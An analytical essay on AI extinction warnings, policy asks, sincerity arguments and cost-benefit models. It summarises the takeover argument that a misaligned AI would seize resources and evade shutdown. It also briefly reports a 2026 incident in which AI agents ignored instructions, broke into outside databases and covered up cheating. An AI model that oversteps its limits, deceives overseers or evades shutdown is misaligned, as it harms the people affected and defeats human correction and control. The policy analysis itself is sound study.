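# Extinction Warnings and Modest Policy Asks in AI Advocacy

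## Extinction warnings, policy asks and the two complaints about the gap

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories. Both have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also signed, as did Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. All three companies are among those that build the most capable AI systems.

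In September 2025 California adopted SB 53, a law that Anthropic supported. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their own safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't limit what they build. Legislative staff called this a "very light-touch approach" in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) and noted that the bill prescribes no particular standards for what developers disclose.

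Amodei signed a warning that AI might kill everyone, and two years later his company backed a law that mostly requires paperwork. Other people who give the same warning want governments to ban the most advanced AI worldwide. Critics accuse advocates who ask for little of not meaning what they say, and call those who ask for a worldwide ban fanatics.

A public statement that AI could cause the death of all humans is an *extinction claim*, with or without a probability attached. An *ask* is a specific request an advocate makes to a government or a company. The 2023 statement was an extinction claim with no ask beyond the word "priority". Its preamble, as quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), said the statement was succinct because people find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and a short statement might "open up discussion". In *Statement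 on AI Extinction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the organisers added that they hoped to bring the subject further into the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians regard as acceptable to discuss at a given time. Leaving out policy presumably made the statement easier to sign, and it left signatories free to make different asks afterwards, or none.

### What the warning is about

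Most extinction claims concern *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. Nobody has built it. The campaign group ControlAI, in *Superintelligent AI*, defines it by power instead, as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation", and thinks it could arrive before 2030. The two definitions can cover different systems, since a system might outthink everyone at mathematics and have no means of acting on the world. The worry is that a system with enough skill at planning, persuasion and engineering would gain that power.

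The argument that superintelligence could end humanity goes roughly like this. Developers do not write an AI's aims into it. They train it on examples and rewards, and afterwards they can watch what it does but cannot reliably tell what it is aiming at. Training could leave a very capable system with aims somewhat different from the ones they intended. Almost any aim is easier to reach with more resources and without people who might switch the system off, so the system would have reason to acquire resources and evade those people. If it were also better than people at strategy, hacking and technology, it would succeed. Humans might then die because they were in the way or because the system used up something they needed, much as people destroy an anthill when they build a road. ControlAI's version rests on the claim that no method exists to contain or control such a system.

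People reject this argument at different steps. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that developers could lose control of a model, but he thinks the danger depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can look inside it and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He writes that the risks can become "very small" with the right choices. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a sceptical essay in Breakthrough Journal, questions whether current systems act on motives of their own at all. It extends this doubt even to the Hugging Face incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents ignored instructions, broke into outside databases and covered up their cheating. The essay warns instead about powerful software in the hands of governments and criminals.

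### What a probability of extinction does and does not mean

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction vary widely. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent (quoted in Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*). Nate Soares wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, and commenters on his essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) mention people whose estimates are around 1 per cent, 25 per cent and over 90 per cent.

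A figure of this kind is a degree of belief, roughly the odds at which the speaker would think a bet fair. Unlike an insurer's figure for house fires, it can't be checked against past cases, because we have no record of civilisations that built superintelligence and whether they survived. Even if ten experts agreed on Hubinger's number, they would only be pooling their judgement.

The number also leaves out the conditions it depends on. Suppose one researcher thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that someone builds superintelligence within ten years, and a 50 per cent chance that it then kills everyone. A colleague puts those chances at 90 and 11 per cent. Leaving other routes to extinction aside, both will report about 10 per cent, though only the colleague expects humanity to survive superintelligence. The estimate depends on people's conduct too. Soares remarks that a person may give a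 lowish figure because he expects humanity to come to its senses, while still believing that the present course leads to disaster. Amodei goes further and rejects the picture of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of catastrophe, because what developers and governments do changes the chance.

Putting the chance of extinction at one in ten does show that the speaker considers it a real possibility, far more likely than a one-in-a-million risk. Soares complains about people who believe the danger is substantial but argue that even a tiny chance deserves attention. Listeners hear that argument all the time, as one of his readers observed, and have learned to ignore it. But the probability of extinction, whether high or low, doesn't determine what should be done about it.

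### Five sizes of ask

The *size* of an ask is how much it would restrict AI development. Most of what advocates have proposed fits on a scale of five steps, from lightest to heaviest.

1. Disclosure. A *disclosure rule* makes developers publish safety plans or report incidents and does not limit what they build. SB 53 is the example.
2. Outside audit. Someone independent checks the developer. An earlier draft of SB 53 contained such a clause, which survives in the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025): from January 2030 a large developer would have had to hire an auditor every year to assess whether it had kept to its own safety protocol. Legislators took the clause out before the law passed.
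3. Licence or approval. The developer needs a permission that the government can refuse. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed in June 2026 to treat the most powerful models as the US treats aircraft, with mandatory outside testing for a few specific dangers and a government power to block a release.
4. Cap or pause. Development stops at a certain level, or for a certain time. An open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month moratorium on research towards AI more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Two months later no moratorium had followed, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*.
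5. Prohibition by treaty. Countries agree that nobody may build the thing. Yudkowsky and Soares ask for this in *Shut It Down*, an online supplement to their book, where they call on humanity to "globally ban advanced AI development for a long period of time".

Policy asks of several sizes need a line between ordinary and frontier AI, and advocates usually draw it by computing power. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as one multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A *compute threshold* is a line defined by the number of these operations used in training. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's online archive (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A machine doing a billion billion operations a second would take a little over three years to reach it.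 Under SB 53, a developer that crosses the threshold has to publish certain documents. Amodei's June proposal uses a threshold to decide which models need testing, and under a cap, a threshold would mark the point where training has to stop.

Real proposals do not always fit on one step. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until federal rules exist. It combines a pause with a prohibition, but without a treaty. An ask can also belong to a high step but do little. In October 2026 the press obtained a draft Anthropic bill that would give the government power to stop a model, which makes it a form of approval. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, however, the power would apply only to an imminent risk of at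 least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. Only the Commerce Department could bring the case, and only before federal judges in Washington.

### The two complaints

The *charge of insincerity* is the argument that someone who asks for little cannot believe the extinction claim. Soares, who does believe it, thinks listeners reason this way and are entitled to. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Soares describes it as more or less a requirement to file annual safety reports, and asks why people who expected everyone to die would propose that. "People can often tell when you're being fishy," he writes. As evidence he cites Senator Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance, who described AI regulation as a handicap in the race with China and a gift to established companies. The objection about established companies is a complaint about *regulatory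 capture*, meaning rules that end up serving the firms they should restrain.

That evidence is weak. Politicians would talk like this if they had never heard the extinction claim, or if they had heard it and thought it silly. Soares concedes that a friend who helped write the bill read the same events the opposite way. "Annual safety reports" probably understates SB 1047 too, since the Assembly committee's staff described its successor, SB 53, as much narrower. Still, the suspicion is easy to understand, because people will doubt a warning of extinction when the person giving it asks only for modest measures.

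Outsiders state the charge more bluntly. The Zeteo essay compares Hubinger's 10 per cent with Anthropic's 50-death threshold and raises the question of whether people inside the laboratories are building an extinction machine or committing fraud. The comparison is a little unfair, because a threshold of 50 deaths also covers extinction. The word "imminent" deserves more criticism, since regulators may find it hard to prove that a danger is imminent when it arrives without warning. Some critics objected before any policy ask was made. On the day the 2023 statement appeared, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies AI's present harms, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm", and the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff called it bluffing. They objected to the speakers' motives, and it is unclear whether a larger ask would have changed their minds.

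The *worry about sounding extreme* is the concern that an ask matched to an extinction claim will make the speaker seem unreasonable. A worldwide ban would need the agreement of rival powers, and it would use a danger that nobody has yet seen to justify stopping work on a technology that many people find useful. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* gives the usual objection even to a pause, which is that the United States and China are each too afraid of falling behind for it to last. The worry is also tactical. A LessWrong commenter on *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger* argued that a stricter SB 1047 would have been easier to attack and that fewer people would have called it a step in the right direction. People may also stop listening to an advocate's smaller requests if he becomes known for wild demands.

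Some of this harm comes from the warning itself, whatever policy the speaker asks for. In the autumn of 2026, President Trump wrote that he was breaking the "hoax" that AI would destroy the world, and he mocked the idea of robots marching into cities. Proposing only a modest bill does not protect a speaker from that kind of mockery.

The same advocate or bill can face both complaints. Soares thought SB 1047 was far too weak, while the friend who helped draft it thought it failed because it was slightly too controversial. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) reported that his company was accused of "hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture" for its public warnings and its advocacy of regulation. Doomerism is the complaint that he sounds extreme, and the other two are charges of insincerity.

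In November 2026 Amodei asked for more, including tests that could block a model and a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI. He also repeated that a pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable". Most of the people quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* thought this was still too little. Sanders said a driver heading for a cliff hits the brakes. Charlie Bullock of the policy institute LawAI liked much of the essay but didn't believe Anthropic would act on it, because the one federal bill its lobbyists had supported did none of what the essay recommends. After Amodei asked for more, the charge of insincerity shifted from his words to Anthropic's lobbying.

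### Three questions in one quarrel

People who argue about the gap between warning and ask are often answering different questions. One is what someone who believes the warning should ask for, which depends on what would reduce the danger, what drawbacks it would have and what governments might be persuaded to do. One reader of Soares's essay, who thinks in terms of a 25 per cent risk, said he could not honestly tell people that AI development should simply stop, because he could imagine many ways a movement to stop it would make matters worse. He may be wrong, but he can hold this view without doubting the danger.

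A small ask is evidence against a speaker's sincerity only to the extent that insincere people are more likely to make it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 per cent of sincere believers would ask only for disclosure, and that 90 per cent of people using the warning for publicity would do the same. A listener who began at even odds that the speaker was sincere should then come down to 40 per cent, which is a real shift but far from proof. The actual figures may be closer together, since people on both sides of the argument ask for disclosure. Baker's institute, which dismissed the extinction talk, also wanted regulation to concentrate on transparency and accountability. A small ask may also reflect what the speaker believes about remedies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Amodei's whole position requires him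 to think that careful operation and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. Mowshowitz finds this woefully inadequate, but he is alleging a mistake about safety, which a sincere person can make.

Audiences may not respond to an ask according to its merits, so their response has to be observed. A ban could be the right ask and lose every vote, while a disclosure rule could pass easily but leave the legislators who voted for it thinking the danger is on the scale of a train crash. It is also hard to tell what caused a response. In September 2026, after two Anthropic researchers warned of extinction, growing numbers of US lawmakers called for new rules, according to BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026). But the warnings came at the end of a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems, so the lawmakers may have been responding to the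 break-ins as much as to the researchers. A commenter under Soares's essay made a similar point in 2025, arguing that the Overton window in Washington had moved almost entirely because AI systems had improved, and hardly at all because of how anyone talked about them.

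## Whether a large risk implies a large demand

American safety regulators put a price on small reductions in the chance of dying to decide which safeguards are worth their cost. They usually use about $10 million for each *statistical life*. If a measure spares each of 100,000 people a one-in-100,000 chance of death, it prevents one death on average, and regulators will accept a cost of up to $100 a person. At the same rate, eliminating a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than the roughly $85,000 a person that the United States produces in a year.

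Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from this $100,000. Jones, an economist at Stanford, assumes that somebody will develop advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it less likely to kill everyone. The $100,000 protects the rest of a person's life, so people can spread it over the years before the danger arrives. If that is ten or twenty years, giving up 5 to 10 per cent of income annually could be reasonable, provided the money removes the whole risk. For comparison, the US lost nearly 4 per cent of GDP when people cut back their activity during Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3 per cent, though Jones doesn't claim that 4 per cent was the right amount.

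### How Jones gets from a risk to a budget

In the model, a typical person splits income between ordinary consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction, which either strikes or doesn't at the end of a period of about ten years. If s is the share of income that goes on reducing the risk, the best choice of s satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The value of life is $10 million divided by the average American's yearly consumption of $56,000, or about 180. Jones puts effectiveness at a cautious 0.01 and the risk at 1 per cent, which makes the right-hand side 1.8 per cent.

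The fuller version adds diminishing returns and a part of the risk that spending cannot reduce. In the baseline case, Jones supposes that half of a 1 per cent risk cannot be removed, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. If a life is valued at $10 million, the best course is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent.

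Nobody knows how large the risk is or how well money would reduce it, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random. The risk ranged from 0 to 2 per cent, the share of it that spending could remove from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best budget averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. When he allowed risks of up to 10 per cent, the average rose to 20.7 per cent. These figures count only people alive today. Adding one future generation, the same size as the present population, raises the baseline budget from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent. Jones told Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, that the US should spend at least 1 per cent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

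In a third of the runs, though, the best budget was zero. Jones's rough rule is that spending is worthwhile when the product of three numbers is above 1: the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate (0.5 in the baseline), the number of years (10), and the value of the lives that money could save, as a fraction of a year's GDP (0.6). The baseline product is 3. If the risk is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the product falls to 0.3 and the best budget is zero. The product also falls below 1 if the risk stays at 1 per cent but money can remove only a tenth of it. By the same rule, someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent should spend nothing only if less than about a sixtieth of it is removable. A larger risk makes it harder to justify spending nothing, but the case for spending always depends on having a remedy that works.

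Spending on safety is also separate from restricting developers. A government could spend 5 per cent of GDP on safety research and leave developers free to build what they liked, or it could ban superintelligence at modest public expense. Jones does suggest taxing GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, to pay for safety research. But while his results are evidence against asking for too little money, they don't settle where between disclosure and prohibition a policy request should fall.

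### A small law and a large treaty

An invented example shows why someone who believes the risk is large might still ask for little. Suppose an advocate thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI kills everyone. A disclosure law has a 60 per cent chance of passing and would cut that risk by 0.2 percentage points, so the expected reduction is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 points. A treaty would cut the risk by 10 points, fifty times as much, but countries are much less likely to agree to it. The treaty's expected reduction is larger than the law's only if the chance of agreement exceeds 0.12 ÷ 10, or 1.2 per cent.

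If the chance of a treaty is 5 per cent, the treaty is worth 0.5 points and is easily the better ask. If the chance is half a per cent, it is worth 0.05 points and is the worse ask. So people who agree about the danger can disagree about the ask because one thinks diplomacy is hopeless and the other thinks it is only unlikely. Few people can confidently tell a 1 per cent chance of a treaty from a 3 per cent chance.

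The break-even chance moves a good deal when the other inputs change:

| Change to the example | Value of the law | Treaty wins if its chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 points | 1.2% |
| The law cuts the risk by 1 point | 0.6 points | 6% |
| The law has only a 20% chance | 0.04 points | 0.4% |
| Countries cheat, and the treaty cuts the risk by only 2 points | 0.12 points | 6% |
| A failed treaty campaign adds 0.1 points to the risk | 0.12 points | 2.2% |
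| The law achieves nothing | 0 | 0% |

The last row describes people who think partial measures add no safety at all. If they are right, any chance of a treaty is better than any chance of a disclosure law.

The comparison between the law and the treaty hardly depends on the risk being 20 per cent. The law removes a hundredth of the risk and the treaty removes half. If those proportions hold when the risk is 2 per cent, the law is worth 0.012 points and the treaty up to 1 point, and the break-even chance is still 1.2 per cent. The size of the risk matters when the advocate weighs either measure against its cost. At 20 per cent, even the law's 0.12 points are worth $12,000 a person at the regulators' price, or about $4 trillion across the American population. In return, the law requires some paperwork from developers.

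An advocate can also ask for both. If the two campaigns don't affect each other, their values roughly add up, so with a 1 per cent chance of a treaty the pair is worth 0.22 points. The usual worry is that talk of a treaty will frighten legislators away from the law. In this example, the law's chance would have to fall from 60 per cent to 10 per cent before asking for the law alone was better. If the treaty's chance were 0.2 per cent, a fall to 50 per cent would be enough. Passing the law could also make a treaty less likely, if governments felt they had dealt with the problem. A drop of 2 percentage points in the treaty's chance would cancel the law's benefit.

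Most advocates also have limited time and money, so they have to ask what difference their own effort would make. In the example, raising the law's chance by one percentage point is worth the same as raising the treaty's chance by a fiftieth of a point. A lobbyist in Sacramento may be able to do the first but not know how to do the second.

### The cost of going without

Unlike a disclosure law, a ban would deprive people of any good that superintelligence would have done them. Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work did much to spread the worry about superintelligence, examines this loss in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. He thinks the common comparison with Russian roulette is misleading, because a person who declines to play roulette is safe. About 170,000 people die every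 day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure most of what kills them.

His simplest model has two options, launching now or never. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that after a successful launch, medicine would give everyone the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 per cent.

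This figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the same formula would give a limit of about 33 per cent. In the model, the thousandth year of life also counts as much as the coming year, and Bostrom concedes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. His later models allow for this, and for the possibility that waiting makes AI safer. The best delay is then usually months or a few years, though it is longer when the starting risk is very high and safety research is slow. In the worst cases it is best never to launch. He tends to favour developing the capability quickly and then pausing before using it, because researchers will learn most once they have the real system to study.

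Under Bostrom's assumptions, the treaty in the example can leave people alive today worse off. Suppose it cuts the risk from 20 to 10 per cent but takes ten years. With 40 years of life left on average, roughly 22 per cent of people alive today would die during the wait. A person's chance of living to see a successful launch would be 80 per cent without the treaty and about 70 per cent with it. The treaty would leave them better off only if it achieved the same reduction within about five years. Someone can therefore sincerely believe there is a one-in-five chance of extinction and still oppose a ban.

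But the deaths during the wait count against the treaty only if superintelligence would have saved those people. The calculation also leaves out everyone not yet born. Extinction would take away all future lives, while a delay only postpones the benefits, and Bostrom himself found in 2003 that very long delays could be best if future people count. A note above the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns that the paper omits other important factors that would matter to an all-things-considered choice of timeline. In *full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström still reads the paper as an argument for acceleration, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

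Bostrom says his analysis does not imply any particular policy, but he lists ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Governments might pause too early and be unwilling to do it again when it mattered. Developers might move to secret or military projects. If nobody heeded the call and no catastrophe followed, the people who gave the warning would lose credibility. He also says a failed campaign might have a benefit, because governments might fund safety research as a more acceptable alternative to a pause. In the example, the loss of credibility would raise the treaty's break-even chance and the extra funding would lower it, but nobody has good estimates of either effect.

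### Reading sincerity from an ask

Bayes' rule gives the effect that a piece of evidence should have on a belief. Applied to the charge of insincerity, it says

odds of sincerity after the ask = odds before × (share of sincere speakers who would make it ÷ share of insincere speakers who would make it)

With the invented figures used earlier, the ratio is 60 to 90, or two-thirds, which lowers a listener's belief from 50 per cent to 40 per cent. If only 10 per cent of sincere speakers would ask for little, the ratio is one-ninth and belief falls to 10 per cent.

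Almost everyone agrees that a company using the warning for publicity would prefer light rules. How strongly a small ask suggests insincerity therefore depends on how often sincere people also ask for little, which depends on their reasons. An advocate who gives the treaty a half per cent chance has reason to put his effort into the law. Someone who shares Bostrom's view of the benefits has reason to ask for a short pause at most, and someone who thinks careful developers can handle the danger has reason to ask for audits. If such people are common among those who fear extinction, a small ask is weak evidence that the person making it is insincere.

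A better question for critics is why the advocate doesn't ask for both. In the example, asking for the law alone made sense only if mentioning the treaty would badly damage the law's chances. So an advocate who asks for disclosure and stays silent about larger measures needs to believe that mentioning them would probably do similar damage, or that they would be a mistake. Either belief can be sincere, but a listener can reasonably ask the advocate to state it.

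The rule applies to large asks too. On the same figures, 40 per cent of sincere speakers and 10 per cent of insincere ones would ask for a lot, so a listener who starts at even odds should become 80 per cent confident that a speaker who makes a large ask is sincere. Anyone who treats a small ask as damning should therefore treat a demand for a worldwide ban as a good sign of sincerity. A critic who calls both modest and radical advocates frauds must be relying on something other than what they ask for.

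A listener can be misled by treating repeated choices as independent evidence. If a company supports five modest bills in a row, applying the two-thirds ratio five times would lower a probability of 50 per cent to about 12 per cent. But all five choices probably have the same cause, perhaps a belief that modest bills are the ones that pass, so the fifth bill adds little to what the listener learned from the first.

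### Whether the worried bet against the market

The economist Tyler Cowen judges people's sincerity by their investments, and he asks why those who expect catastrophe aren't betting that share prices will fall. In *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), on the blog Marginal Revolution, he suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options "seriously out of the money" and treating any loss as the cost of insurance. A put is a right to sell shares at a fixed price. When that price is far below today's, the put costs little and pays only if the market collapses. Cowen says that people's bets on a fall "reveal your true soul", and he suspects that the worried don't make them because deep down they don't expect things to be so bad.

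Cowen was answering the writer Tom Chivers, who had said that he expects AI to boost the economy enormously, which would make betting against shares a terrible idea, and that he also sees some chance that it kills everyone, which would make the bet pointless. Cowen replied that most bad scenarios pass through stages of visible catastrophe, when an investor could profit from the bet. Two years earlier, Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024) had argued that people who expect no fall in the market before the end are predicting that neither events nor their own arguments will persuade any more investors, which is an odd prediction for a campaigner to make. Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024) adds that people who ask why they should have to gamble have misunderstood, because the bet would be a hedge for someone with their views.

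Cowen's test is flawed because put options pay their holders nothing if everyone dies. Suppose a worried person gives a 70 per cent chance to a boom, 20 per cent to sudden extinction and 10 per cent to a slow disaster that everyone can see coming. Puts pay only in the slow disaster. Whether they are a good buy depends mostly on how that 10 per cent compares with the chance of a crash already built into their price, and the 20 per cent for extinction matters little. The test therefore measures whether people expect a visible disaster first, and someone can believe the extinction claim without expecting one.

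Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, reports that people worried about AI have given him mostly optimistic investment advice. They told him to buy shares in Nvidia, which makes AI chips, and some favour options that pay if the whole market soars. They believe that AI will be extraordinarily powerful, which matters more to an investor than whether it might later kill everyone. The opposite market view is that AI is a bubble. Yglesias finds it "a little embarrassing" that the worried are so hard to tell apart from the optimists. This is a fair criticism, since outsiders will find it hard to detect a belief that never leads to different choices.

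The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish looked for the same belief in interest rates. They argued in early 2023 that people who expect either explosive growth or extinction have less reason to save, which should raise real interest rates. Because rates were low, they concluded that investors did not believe transformative AI would arrive within ten years. This is evidence of what investors in general believed at the time, but it doesn't help much in judging whether a particular advocate is honest. A bet on higher rates also would not show whether someone fears AI or welcomes it.

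Strange Loop Canon's *betting on ai risk* starts out sympathetic to Cowen but ends with a partial concession. It first argues that people who expect to convince others should also expect prices to follow, and so should keep buying long-dated puts. But an investor can run out of money before prices move. For anyone who expects a sudden end at an unforeseeable time, it concludes that there may be no bet to make, though such people can still stake their time and reputation on public advocacy. It also objects that this version of the belief is unfalsifiable. One of its readers had met people who proudly refuse to save for retirement because of AI, and doubted that principle had much to do with it.

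Very few people buy puts every year, whatever their views. If 10 per cent of sincere speakers and 5 per cent of insincere ones bought them, a listener who was 50 per cent confident that a speaker was sincere would drop only to 49 per cent on learning that the speaker had not. Cowen's point about persuasion is more useful. A campaigner who thought a worldwide ban was likely would have a good reason to bet against Nvidia, but one who gave it a 2 per cent chance would have almost none.

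### Whether a real believer would do something desperate

A cruder argument is that anyone who truly expected everyone to die would resort to violence, so people who live normally can't believe it. Some opponents instead argue that the extinction claim must be false, or at least shouldn't be made, because someone might use it to justify violence. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) answers both arguments and points out that a claim doesn't become false because people could misuse it.

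He argues that violence is wrong and would not work. He distinguishes lawful force, which people can predict and avoid by obeying known rules, from unlawful violence, which they cannot predict. The treaty he wants would rely on lawful force, and he thinks people would be right to be frightened and offended by unlawful violence. He says unlawful violence could not stop superintelligence because a ban has to hold everywhere to be useful, and if one researcher or company dropped out, others would continue with the same chips. He adds that nonviolent movements succeed more often than violent ones, which lose the sympathy of the public and politicians.

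People who expect anyone sincerely worried about extinction to turn to violence assume that desperation makes a useless act useful. Yudkowsky asks how sure parents would have to be that their child had cancer before they started killing puppies. Their certainty doesn't matter, because killing puppies doesn't cure cancer. He also recalls the people who feared in 1945 that nuclear weapons would spread until somebody used them. Nobody told them to prove they were sincere by attacking the owners of uranium mines. They worked for years on an international system to limit that spread, and the United States and the Soviet Union both cooperated.

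This reply is sound, because a belief about danger leads someone to act only if they also believe the act would help, and here that second belief is false. It is less complete for lawful sacrifices, such as leaving a well-paid job at an AI company. Yudkowsky accepts that researchers are right when they say others would take their place, "whether or not you consider it an excuse". Still, an insincere person would rarely give up a large salary, so a researcher who does so gives much stronger evidence of sincerity than a statement would, even if leaving changes nothing about AI. Most asks, whether for annual reports or a worldwide ban, require little sacrifice from the speaker. They are better evidence of sincerity when the speaker would lose money if the government agreed.

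### Why "even a tiny chance" sounds like a trick

Advocates sometimes try to avoid arguing over probabilities by saying that even a tiny chance of extinction deserves action because so much is at stake. Philosophers call the weakness in this argument *Pascal's mugging*, after Blaise Pascal's case for betting on the existence of God. In the story, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a huge reward. You don't believe him, but he can keep raising the reward until, multiplied by the tiny probability you give it, it is worth more than the wallet. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people comes to 8,000 deaths on average, but a listener who accepted that as a reason to act would have to accept the same calculation for every catastrophe anyone invented, even without evidence.

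Some listeners distrust such arguments as well as ignoring them. A commenter on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* had read many critics who thought the whole case for AI safety was a low probability multiplied by a terrible outcome, and who regarded it as a dishonest trick. Soares rejects the argument. He thinks hardly anyone who has studied the subject considers the chance "really small", and that advocates who retreat to that position do a lot of damage. His alternative begins "I'm not talking about a tiny risk." A speaker who privately puts the danger at 25 per cent but argues from a tiny chance is hiding his opinion, and listeners who sense this have better reason to be suspicious than a small ask would give them.

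Jones doesn't need the argument either. He counts only people alive today, uses the price that regulators already use, and gets a large budget from a risk of 1 per cent. With his other baseline inputs, a risk of 0.1 per cent justifies spending nothing, whereas in the mugging no risk is too small to count. One per cent isn't tiny in any case, and few people would board an aircraft with that chance of crashing. An advocate who believes the risk is 1 per cent can say so and ask for a great deal of money for safety research. A ban would be harder to justify to people who think as Bostrom does, because in most of his models a risk that low is a reason to launch at once or after a short wait.

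## What people who warned of extinction have asked for

Between March 2023 and November 2026, people who had warned that AI could kill everyone or escape human control asked for measures ranging from published safety plans to a ban on superintelligence. The table lists thirteen of these requests with the danger each speaker described at the time.

Most of the wording comes from the speakers' own documents. Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) reproduces the July 2026 letter in full. NDTV Profit (2026) reported the speech by Alex Turner, a former AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind. SiliconANGLE (2026) and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quoted two of Amodei's essays. Three rows come from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. It organised the pause letter of March 2023 and the Statement on Superintelligence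 of October 2025, and its president, Aguirre, made further demands in his *Statement* (2026). The last row comes from OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

| Date | Who asked | Danger described | What they asked for | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2023 | Signatories of the pause letter | "loss of control of our civilization" | "immediately pause for at least 6 months" training beyond GPT-4 | Pause |
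| May 2023 | Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, in the Senate | "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong" | An agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" | Licence |
| May 2023 | Signatories of the extinction statement | "the risk of extinction from AI" | "a global priority" | None |
| Jul 2023 | Amodei, in the Senate | Large-scale biological attacks within two or three years | Tests that models must pass before release | Approval |
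| Oct 2025 | Signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence | "even potential human extinction" | "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" | Prohibition, no treaty named |
| Jan 2026 | Amodei | "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023 | Laws making developers open about their safety practices | Disclosure |
| Jun 2026 | Amodei | "serious AI autonomy risks" | Mandatory testing and a government power to block models | Approval |
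| Jul 2026 | 1,224 employees of AI companies | Progress "beyond our ability to understand or control" | "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" | Preparation for a cap |
| Sep 2026 | Amodei | A more capable swarm of agents "could have caused catastrophic damage" | Outside evaluators inside companies, then agreed limits on speed | Audit, then cap |
| Sep 2026 | Anthony Aguirre, Future of Life Institute | "uncontrollable AI systems" | Licences, criminal liability, a halt to "the most dangerous capabilities" | Licence and partial ban |
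| Oct 2026 | Alex Turner | A one-in-three chance of extinction or a derailed civilisation | Auditors, incident reports, licences for large training runs | Licence and cap |
| Nov 2026 | Amodei | Risks that the right choices can make "very small" | Audits, evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves AI | Audit and cap |
| Nov 2026 | OpenAI | People losing control of the future | Limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" | Cap, no details of enforcement |

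Only three of these passages mention extinction, and one of them, the 2023 statement, came with no request. In July 2026, the employees made a definite request without mentioning anyone's death.

### Joint letters

The signatories of the pause letter, dated 22 March 2023, asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly stop on their own. They wanted developers to use the six-month pause to write shared safety protocols that outside experts would audit. They also asked for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research, so their requests covered most of the range from modest to drastic.

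Elon Musk signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, thirteen days after registering his AI company, xAI, in Nevada. He may have believed every word of the letter, but a pause by the leading companies would also have helped a new competitor.

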